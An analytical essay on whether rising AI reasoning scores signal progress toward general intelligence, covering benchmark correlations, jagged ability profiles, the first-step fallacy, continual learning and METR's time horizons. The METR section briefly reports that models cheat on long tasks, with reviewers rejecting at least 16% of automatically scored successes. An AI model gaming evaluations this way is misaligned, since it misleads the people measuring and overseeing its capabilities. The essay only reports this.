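Models' scores in different subjects may be correlated because newer models tend to score higher in each, just as children with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older. Suppose that one model from 2023 scores 20 in mathematics and 30 in law, and another scores 30 in mathematics and 20 in law. One model from 2026 scores 80 in mathematics and 90 in law, and another scores 90 in mathematics and 80 in law. The correlation between mathematics and law scores across all four models is 0.95, yet in each year the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law.

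Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between its benchmarks, but warns that newer models, and models trained with more computation, do better on nearly everything. Any two benchmarks whose results run from 2019 to 2025 will therefore appear to agree. Ilić and Gignac also found a correlation of 0.54 between model size and general ability.

Premise 3 can be true even if reasoning and other abilities improve together because of a shared cause. If more training improves them all at once, better reasoning is a sign of wider improvement, just as bigger feet are a sign of a larger vocabulary in children, since both increase with age. But better reasoning no longer indicates wider improvement when a developer improves it in some other way, such as by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

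Epoch AI considers two explanations for the common dimension. A single deep ability may govern performance on tasks that look unrelated, so that improving it helps with all of them. Or developers may be working separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

A weaker pattern in the scores slightly supports the view that different abilities need separate work. After accounting for the main dimension, Epoch AI found that some models were better at carrying out tasks on a computer and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. It named this pattern "Claudiness" because the five models that fitted it best were all versions of Claude, while the five that fitted it least were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on training Claude to write software and use tools, and this had not made it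 exceptional at mathematics. The pattern is only borderline statistically significant. However, AI companies also spend heavily on specialized training data, which suggests that they don't expect improving one skill to improve all the others.

Real models probably lie in between. Training on ordinary web text gave early language models many skills that had previously taken specialized systems, which is hard to explain if every ability has to be trained separately. But GPT-5.6 was excellent at the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles and poor at the ARC-AGI-3 games. The explanation hardly matters for predicting scores on popular benchmarks as long as companies can afford to work on everything, but it matters a great deal for abilities that nobody is paying to improve, because those will rise with reasoning only if they are deeply connected to it.

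Relatively few benchmarks reward creativity. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 81.5% of the variation among 83 models across six areas of creative work. After differences in fluid reasoning are statistically removed, the factor still accounts for 76.8% of the remaining variation. This suggests that creative ability involves more than reasoning. But the remaining variation could be large or small, so the 76.8% figure doesn't show how well a reasoning score would predict a creativity score.

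### Abilities that the tests leave out

A general factor can be no broader than the set of tests used to find it. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and that AI may need a different set. Burnell and colleagues found three factors where Ilić and Gignac found one, and the blog takes this conflict as a sign that this work has not yet been done for models. None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests involved spatial ability, and they give this as a reason not to call their factor general intelligence.

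Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models tests that psychologists developed for people. One was Raven's matrices, in which a person works out which picture completes a pattern. It is a standard measure of fluid intelligence and a good guide to a person's wider ability. The models' scores on the picture version had a correlation of only 0.09 with their averages on 11 ordinary benchmarks. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but 0.09 is far below the typical correlation between benchmarks of about 0.7.

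The models did much better when the researchers replaced the pictures with text. GPT-5 got 54% of the multiple-choice text problems right, compared with 43% for a small group of people. People did better with the pictures, averaging 81% in an earlier study. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, conclude from similar results that the remaining problem is mostly perception, not reasoning. That seems right, but it counts against premise 3, because it means models became good at abstract reasoning without becoming equally good at seeing.

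In another test, a game, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already known to be empty. People mainly struggled to remember what they had opened, and with a full record of their moves they scored 0.98 out of 1. The models always had such a record, yet some scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5 scored 0.63 from pictures alone and 0.99 when it also had a text description containing the same information. People and models can therefore get similar scores on a task while finding different parts of it hard.

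### The ten-ability AGI score

If a general factor can't show which abilities a model lacks, each ability has to be tested separately, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Their results for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are below, with each of the ten abilities scored out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
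| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

This is a jagged profile, with very high ability in some areas and very low ability in others, and it offers a simple test of premise 3. Reasoning and mathematics improved greatly between the two models, while memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve at all. Vision and hearing also improved, but the GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues scored couldn't take in images or sound, and OpenAI had to build in support for both, which better reasoning would not have provided.

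The zero for memory storage means that neither model could, for example, summarize the ending of a novel draft that a user had shown it the day before. Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Hiscott note that a model can hide this weakness by keeping a very long conversation in its context, which they call a "capability contortion". This becomes impractical over weeks or months. They think ordinary engineering will close most of the other gaps, but that lasting memory will take a breakthrough.

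Hendrycks and colleagues had not published scores for any 2026 model by August of that year, and their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A successor to GPT-5 that was perfect at mathematics and reasoning but otherwise no better would score 60%. A higher score would require improvement in other abilities, such as vision, hearing and memory. Khoja forecast a 50% chance that a model would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and has said that later models made him more confident in that forecast.

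Another assessor could reach a different total, because Hendrycks and colleagues provide a list of abilities with sample tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. For instance, GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, which they illustrate with a card-sorting test where the player must notice that the rule has changed. Of the tests Haznitrama and colleagues gave, however, models did best on a version of this one, and several scored in the human range. The choice of model also matters. GPT-5 got no credit for avoiding made-up facts, but Khoja and Hiscott report that Claude models of the time made up far fewer.

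### Averages and weakest links

Adding up the points allows a strength to cancel out a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that abilities depend on each other, so a system that fails completely at one of them isn't general however good it is at the others. He uses a family of averages that can be more or less forgiving:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

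Each s is the score for one ability. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest score as p goes to −∞.

Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 10% on memory. Its developer can either raise reasoning from 90% to 100% or raise memory from 10% to 20%.

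| Measure | At the start | Better reasoning | Better memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| Geometric mean | 72% | 73% | 77% |
| Harmonic mean | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Lowest score | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The two improvements raise the arithmetic mean by the same amount, but perfect reasoning adds little or nothing under every other measure, and the developer would do better by those measures to work on memory.

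Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% on it and GPT-5 scores 24%. The imaginary office system, which scores 90% under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, would score about 38%.

One problem with Fourati's measure is that the score depends on how zeros are replaced. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one thousandth instead would give the same model about 32%. The measure also exaggerates the first small improvement from zero. If the office system's memory went from 0% to 10%, its overall score would double, from about 38% to about 77%.

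Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's score of 24% is close to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2. This now looks like a coincidence, because models passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 within a year, and a model with no lasting memory cannot score close to that on Fourati's scale.

The best way to combine scores depends on how far one ability can make up for another in practice. The arithmetic mean suits a case like an accountant with a poor memory, who can manage by keeping good notes. But if a surgeon can't see, knowledge of anatomy won't make up for it, so the lowest score is the better measure. Real work includes both kinds of case, so no single formula is likely to be right for all of it. However, a system with 100% on every ability scores 100% on all of these measures.

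### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 a group at Google DeepMind proposed a way of comparing AI with people that doesn't combine the results into a single score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier measures cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Burnell also led the 2023 three-factor study, and the group included Shane Legg, whose checklist for a proto-AGI dates from 2011.

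They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues mainly in adding attention, metacognition and social skills, and in leaving speed to be measured separately.

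Testers would give a system a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, and give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. A system below the median on even one would probably struggle with some real work. The group considers that a system above the median on all ten would match the cognitive abilities of at least half the sample.

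Most people would fail that last standard, which requires being above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. With correlations of 0.5 between faculties, about the usual figure for mental tests, roughly one in 11 would (assuming that scores follow a normal distribution). The people who fail are also generally intelligent, so a system could fall short of this standard and still be as versatile as an ordinary person.

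The DeepMind paper profiles imaginary systems because good tests don't exist yet for several of the faculties. The gaps are largest for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public contest to design tests for five abilities. Once the tests exist, profiles of two successive models would be far better evidence about premise 3 than another correlation between benchmarks, especially if the developer had mainly worked on reasoning between the two.

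## Whether a partial general intelligence is a step toward a full one

Premise 4 is that a system with more of the abilities that make up general intelligence is a step toward a system with all of them. People who say "proto-AGI" usually assume this too. In one sense this is true, since a system with nine of ten abilities lacks fewer than a system with six. But the argument depends on a stronger claim, that developers can get the remaining abilities by developing the same design further. If they have to start again with a different design, they have made much less progress than nine out of ten suggests.

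### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation in the 1950s, coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating early success as a sign that the rest will follow. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the phrase. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared the mistake to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. The monkey's gain in height is real and measurable, but climbing can't take it higher than the top of the tree.

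Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, adds that someone who has early success may have overlooked a serious problem further on. *The AI Progress Paradox* points out that with chess, for example, people could recognize only in hindsight how little the methods behind good programs had to do with general intelligence.

Mitchell also gives a reason to doubt that better reasoning in particular is a step toward general intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it works only because of much older, unconscious knowledge about perceiving and moving. If he was right, a machine could become very good at reasoning problems and still lack most of what makes people generally intelligent.

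Machine translation, Bar-Hillel's own field, is a good test of the idea because we know how it turned out. In 1952 researchers simulated by hand a program that replaced each Russian word with one or more English ones, and an expert reader could usually make sense of the result. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) agreed that the field had made great strides but thought it had reached an impasse. Human translators rely on background knowledge that no dictionary or grammar contains. A physicist who reads "slow neutrons and protons" generally knows whether the protons are slow too, while a program has to guess. He concluded that machine translation would never approach the quality of a qualified human translator's, and that speculation about using machines that learn was premature at best.

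The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that a program could work out what a word means by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel (1960) found a "fateful fallacy" in this argument, but learning machines later proved him wrong. Popula's *machine translation* (2018) observes that Weaver's idea describes present-day systems like Google Translate very accurately. Bar-Hillel was right, however, that the field would need a radical change of approach. Other people eventually built successful systems by a different method, not by improving the dictionary programs.

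### How to tell whether AI is up a tree

One sign that a partial general intelligence is not a step toward a full one would be that scores stop rising even though developers keep spending more. Another would be that scores rise while some necessary ability doesn't improve at all, as happened with long-term memory storage between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This second sign is easy to misread, because the score for an ability may stay at zero only until developers start to work on it. The clearest sign would be that somebody supplies the missing ability with a design that doesn't use language models.

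*unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems (hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability) and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That claim is hard to defend for generalization now that GPT-6 Astra has learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need, but it is closer to the truth for continual learning.

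The usual reply to the first-step fallacy is that neural networks have repeatedly passed the points where critics expected them to stop. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the perceptron, an early neural network, could solve only very limited kinds of problem. The networks of the 1980s did well on simple examples but failed on complex ones. After about 2010, larger networks with much more data overcame these limits. Bergstrom and West made a similar mistake about language models in *The First-Step Fallacy*. Their first example of wishful thinking was the belief that models can't do math yet but will keep getting better, and models have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

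It is also hard to tell whether later systems will build on a new one. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk, see and write. That expectation came far too early, but the perceptron was an ancestor of the systems that now talk, see and write. Expert systems, which followed rules that human specialists had written down, were popular with industry in the 1980s but proved too brittle to build on. Anyone who judged the two by their usefulness when they were new would have wrongly favored expert systems.

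The reply has limits. Critics who were wrong about five barriers may still be right about the sixth. "Neural networks" is also a broad family, and if every successful addition to a language model counts as more of the same method, no result could show that the method had stopped working. Demis Hassabis takes a position in between. He told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that he is sure large foundation models will be a key component of AGI, and unsure only whether they will be the whole of it. He thinks one or two more breakthroughs are probably necessary. On that view, premise 4 is true, but more training of the current kind would not be enough to reach AGI.

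### Progress that doesn't show up on tests

The first-step fallacy concerns gains that only look like progress, but real progress could also go unseen. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) note in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* that researchers can think of tests for a finished AGI, such as getting through university as a robot student, but have no good test for being halfway there. They suggest that the lack of one may not be the researchers' fault.

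Goertzel and Wigmore's explanation has two parts. The first, which they call cognitive synergy, is that the components of a general intelligence depend on one another. An AGI that needs ten components might be badly impaired with eight and hardly able to do anything with six or seven, just as two-thirds of a brain may not be much use. The second part is that for any single task, somebody can build a much simpler system that does it better than six of the ten components would. They think this is plausible because a component that has to work with nine others must be more flexible than one that works alone, and so is harder to build. They noticed this while working on Goertzel's OpenCog system.

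If both parts are true, narrow systems will beat an unfinished AGI on every intermediate test, and a funder who relies on the scores will always support the wrong project. This conclusion is convenient for people whose own system has no impressive results. Goertzel and Wigmore recognized that it might look self-serving, and wrote that they would love to have a rigorous test. One reader proposed giving credit for a skill only if the system could show how it had learned it. Goertzel replied that a programmer could build in the finished skill and have the system reveal it gradually.

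*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) restates the idea in category theory, a branch of mathematics, in the hope of eventually proving theorems about how synergy relates to general intelligence. The idea is still a hypothesis, and recent results count against parts of it. One intermediate test that Goertzel and Wigmore mentioned in 2011 was learning to play an arbitrary video game from experience alone, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 requires. Their second assumption implies that a specialized game-player should have done best, but the systems that mastered ARC-AGI-3 were language models that also write software and prove theorems.

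The first assumption leads to a dilemma about GPT-5, which scored zero for long-term memory storage but was still useful for many things. Either GPT-5 was a partial AGI, in which case a general intelligence with a part missing can do quite well, or it was not a partial AGI. Goertzel can accept the second option because he doubts that language models can reach human level.

A milder version of the argument still holds. Burnell and colleagues propose profiles that would measure each mental faculty separately, but a low score for planning might be due to poor memory. Tom Michael, who works in neuropsychological assessment, described the same difficulty in a comment on Goertzel and Wigmore's post. Tests can reliably show that a patient with a brain injury plans badly, but it is much harder to find out which underlying process is damaged.

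### A threshold or a slope

Ban, who reserves "proto-AGI" for machines that no longer need people to correct them, compares their arrival to a change of physical state. Liquid helium bubbles and churns as it cools, but it keeps some resistance to flow until it reaches a particular temperature, when it becomes a superfluid and the resistance vanishes. Ban thinks that AI may similarly take over 20%, 50% or 80% of tasks while people still have to deal with the unexpected ones, but that once a system can handle the unexpected, it can handle everything. Ban concludes that announcing each new model as a step closer to AGI largely misses the point.

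The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. Helium boils at 4.2 degrees above absolute zero and becomes a superfluid at about 2.2. At 2.5 degrees it still flows like an ordinary liquid, but a thermometer would show that it is much closer to the change than it was at 4. Progress toward a threshold can therefore be measured, provided that people measure the right thing. Nobody knows what corresponds to temperature in AI. Reasoning scores might, or they might be more like the bubbles in boiling helium, which don't show how close the change is.

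Steady improvement can also produce a sudden change in results. Small gains in reliability at each step greatly raise the chance of finishing a long job without a mistake, so an employer might see almost no change for years and then a large one.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defends the gradual view in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He expects continual learning to develop the way in-context learning did. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could pick up a task from examples in the prompt, and developers have been improving this ability since. Patel predicted that some company would release a first version of continual learning in 2026, that competitors would soon copy it, and that reaching the human level could take another five to ten years.

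A system with "nine of the ten abilities" is close to complete only if the list of ten is complete, and Patel also gives a reason to doubt such lists. People once thought that general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning would be enough for AGI. Developers have dealt with all three, yet AI still cannot do 95% of office jobs. Patel expects to find in 2030 that continual learning wasn't enough either.

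*foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* is on the threshold side, arguing that a different and much more powerful kind of AI could appear suddenly. One objection is that with so much money at stake, somebody would have found it already. The essay concedes that such late discoveries are rare but gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases.

The two views differ on how often people will have to step in to fix an AI's mistakes. If Ban is right, people should have to do this in nearly every job until the need disappears in all of them at about the same time, including jobs for which no developer has trained a model. If Patel is right, the need should decline steadily, and much earlier in some jobs than in others. The uneven gains so far, with programming and mathematics well ahead, are what Patel would expect. But they don't refute Ban, who can answer that AI hasn't reached the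 threshold yet. Ban also thinks that people will recognize the change only afterward, which makes the threshold view very hard to test in advance.

### Continual learning

Continual learning is the missing part that people mention most often. A model stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons influence one another, and developers freeze these before release. They can't simply let the weights keep changing, because new learning tends to overwrite old. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and that it still affects large ones.

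Patel (2025) based his complaint in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* on over a hundred hours spent building tools to tidy transcripts and choose clips for his podcast. The models did a mediocre job and, unlike a human assistant, never got better at it. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that this failure to improve is a major bottleneck. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, thought the solution was "three or four or five" big papers away. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said his company had some evidence that the problem is easier than it seems.

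Patel doubts that reasoning training will help, because developers are using it to teach models one skill at a time, such as operating a browser or building a financial model in Excel. He describes a dinner where a biologist mentioned having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, since every laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks like this. In his view, human workers are valuable because nobody has to set up a training program for each task.

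Better reasoning could still supply some of what is missing. A model that can work out why it failed can write down the lesson and read it before the next attempt. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested an agent that did this with its weights frozen. With a memory of past results and corrections, Mistral Large succeeded on the first try 2.6 times as often as with a fixed set of documents. The memory also let the agent solve 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. Notes made by one model helped another, which is an advantage over human experience because that is harder to pass on.

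*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is less encouraging. More than 50 experts wrote 120 tasks from professional work, each with five levels. The best system passed 47.7% of all levels and completed all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. If its successes had been scattered at random, it would have completed all five in only about 2.5% of the tasks, so it evidently handled some tasks well and others badly. Across 17 combinations of model and software, feedback and a chance to revise raised the completion rate by a median of only 5.3 percentage points. Most of what these systems achieved therefore came from abilities they already had.

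Progress in continual learning is easy to overestimate. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) warns that on many tests a stronger model may do better from the start, without learning anything during the test. It therefore uses tasks built around hidden patterns that a model could not know from its training, so that scores improve only if the model uses its earlier attempts. A gain on an ordinary reasoning test does not show that the model learned in this way.

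A more direct link between reasoning and learning appeared in November 2026. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that examined its own weights, along with graded answers to practice problems, and edited some of the weights without any training. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But it withdrew five of eight attempts, and three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. Continual learning mainly requires gains to build up, and these did not because each session started from the original weights.

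### Long-term memory

A system can remember facts without getting better at any task. An assistant might recall that a client dislikes phone calls and still write that client bad letters. Hassabis lists memory alongside continual learning, and thinks a model should store only what is important, as the brain does. A context window, the text a model can take into account at once, is not filtered by importance. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already hold about 25 novels' worth of text, but Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) notes that assistants with large context windows still lose track of important details.

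Good reasoning should help a model decide what to remember, but the model also needs somewhere to store it, so developers are changing the design too. Google's Titans adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Google's later Nested Learning uses some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that this was no breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

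*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) reports that current agents keep repeating the same errors and have trouble with outdated or conflicting information. It also notes that many memory tests only ask an agent to recall a fixed history. Such a test would miss an agent that remembers both a customer's old address and the new one but sends the parcel to the old one. Working out which memory to trust is partly a reasoning problem, so better reasoning should help here. The paper proposes leaving the model unchanged and storing what the agent learns in its memory, which would fit Hassabis's view that today's models are a component of AGI.

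### Consistency

Consistency is also on Hassabis's list. Reasoning helps a model catch slips in its own work, but it helps much less with the visual mistakes that dominated *Humanity's First Exam*. This fits Moravec's remark that reasoning depends on older abilities.

Developers may be able to make a model consistent without improving its reasoning or changing its design. For the Tower of Hanoi, Meyerson and colleagues did this by taking a vote among repeated answers at each step. Voting works when mistakes differ from one attempt to the next, but if a model misreads a picture the same way every time, the wrong answer wins.

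### Original invention

Hassabis sets the highest bar here. He thinks an AGI must be able to do what the best human minds have done, such as coming up with general relativity or a new style of painting. He told Kantrowitz that solving a conjecture is much easier than thinking of an important one, and that solving any number of Erdős problems is still far from true invention. When Kantrowitz suggested that this would be superintelligence, he answered that Einstein had managed it with an ordinary human brain. Hardly any individual meets this standard, so it reflects what humans can do as a species. Hendrycks and colleagues instead use the standard of a well-educated adult, which doesn't require this kind of invention.

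Better reasoning supplies some of the creativity that a full general intelligence would need. Solving an open problem often means inventing an object or method that nobody had thought of, and models now do this. But reasoning training doesn't directly teach models to choose questions worth asking, because it rewards answers that a computer can check, and a computer can't check whether a new theory will still matter in 20 years.

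Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI given only the knowledge available up to 1901 could arrive at Einstein's discoveries of 1905, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) gives the cutoff as 1911 and the goal as general relativity. Passing would be very strong evidence of invention, provided no later physics had slipped into the training data. A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text existed in 1901 than exists now and the model might fail only for lack of training data.

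### Using better reasoners to find the missing parts

Better reasoning could bring AGI closer even if language models can't be developed into it. A model that is good at research might help people discover a completely different design. The model would then be a tool for building AGI, without being an early form of it.

Hassabis sees the beginnings of AI self-improvement. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, from May 2026, he describes "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive but the systems do not yet improve on their own. By October he expected AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, so a person can believe that important parts are missing and still expect them soon.

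Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers will find the missing algorithm when they lack the basic learning abilities of a child. But an inventor doesn't need the ability that the invention provides, as the people who designed airplanes could not fly. Models without lasting memory have also solved mathematics problems that had been open for decades. Patel's doubt is more convincing for AI research, where testing an idea may take a long and expensive experiment and researchers learn a lot from their failures.

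The Rio Times mentions a small example of one model improving another. GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%. The small model was still far behind o1, a model from 2024, so Astra had not discovered a better kind of AI. But it had found a useful change to another network by reasoning about that network.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that even people who think AGI needs a new approach should not assume that it is far away. It relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which the time until the next breakthrough is probably about as long as the time since the last. A simple formula that gives the essay's figures is

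P = t / (t + a)

where a is the number of years since the last breakthrough and P is the chance of another within t years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old. The formula therefore gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine.

The result depends heavily on the date from which one counts the years. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting for at least 35 years and have not solved it. With a = 35, the chance of solving it reaches 25% only after nearly 12 years. The formula also assumes that research continues at its usual pace, whereas the essay predicts that AI will speed it up. If research ran twice as fast from now on, the next three years would produce as much research as six years at the usual pace, and the chance of an advance as big as the transformer in that time would rise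 from 25% to 40%.

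## What score gains predict about real work and arrival dates

Employers who plan around test scores, and forecasters who use them to predict an arrival date, rely only on the practical version of the argument, which is that test scores and useful work rise together.

### GPT-6 Astra on games and office tasks

When OpenAI launched Astra, it published scores on both reasoning tests and tests that look more like work. In OSWorld 2.0, a model operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. OpenAI also lists Agents' Last Exam as a test of computer use, and AutomationBench, which covers workflow automation, as a test of professional work. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The ARC-AGI-3 scores all come from ARC Prize's standard harness.

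| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 30.2% | 62.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 73.2% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 55.5% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 26.9% | 41.4% |

ARC-AGI-3 ranks the three models in the same order as all three work tests, while FrontierMath reverses Sol and Opus 5. This is weak evidence that scores on ARC-AGI-3's games can predict performance at work, because a random ranking of three models would have a one in six chance of matching, and the work tests probably overlap.

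A reasoning benchmark can suggest which model will do better at office tasks, but the size of the lead is much harder to predict. With its hidden reasoning preserved, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, about 62 points more than Sol under similar conditions. Its lead over Sol was only 7 points on OSWorld 2.0 and 6 on Agents' Last Exam. On AutomationBench it led by 23 points, more than doubling Sol's score, but still scored below 50%.

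Business Standard described Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld as the share of tasks it completes, but OpenAI labels the figure a partial score, which gives credit for unfinished work, so the share of tasks completed may be lower. But the score also leaves out a gain in speed that users would notice. Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

Newer models still fall short on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. One of the six, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

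### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tries to measure their ability in a unit that is meaningful outside the test. Its time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. The AI is usually several times faster when it succeeds.

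METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly the form

p = 1 / [1 + (t / h)ᵇ]

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

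If h is eight hours and b is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks, 90% of 53-minute tasks and 99% of five-minute tasks. If mistakes are expensive, an employer may therefore be able to leave a model reported as "eight-hour" alone for only a few minutes. METR reports the 50% and 80% points but not the 99% point, which would take many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure.

A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR wants tasks whose parts depend on one another, such as debugging a complicated system where fixing one fault exposes another.

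Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the 50% horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 40 minutes for o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The growth has also sped up. METR (2026), in its January update, put the doubling time at around seven months for 2019 to 2025, while Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts it at about 129 days for the period since 2023.

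Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest estimates on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate.

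Reasoning models seem to explain much of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to these models. *METR Time Horizons* expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up too large a share of computing spending to keep growing so quickly. There was no sign of a slowdown by November.

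These estimates are rough, especially for long tasks. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few that could show the limit of its ability. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. Models also cheat. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had counted as successes. The November tests include longer tasks, which should make it easier to find a model's limit but may increase the reliance on estimated human times, since few people can be paid to spend weeks on a task just to time it.

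The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times a working week, or about 5.6 doublings. From November 2026, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach a year in the middle of 2028. At seven months per doubling, it would take until early 2030.

### Why a week-long horizon doesn't replace a week of work

METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. Its tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and nearly all involve computing. The people it times are skilled but new to the project. An employee who already knows the project may finish a "two-hour" task in far less time.

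Real tasks also tend to be messy. METR measures messiness with 16 factors, and a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of METR's paper, lists some of them. Some mistakes may be irreversible, each attempt may use up something scarce, or the worker may have no easy way to tell whether the work succeeded. These factors lower AI's performance more than people's. But AI has improved at about the same rate on messy tasks as on neat ones, which suggests that messiness delays progress without stopping it.

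Witkin is much harsher in *Against the METR graph*, concluding that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic, since they rarely penalize mistakes or involve other people, and that METR's sample of human workers is small and biased. These are strong reasons not to take a "one week" time horizon literally, but weaker reasons to doubt the trend, because errors in the human completion times would have to grow steadily in one direction to produce years of exponential growth by themselves.

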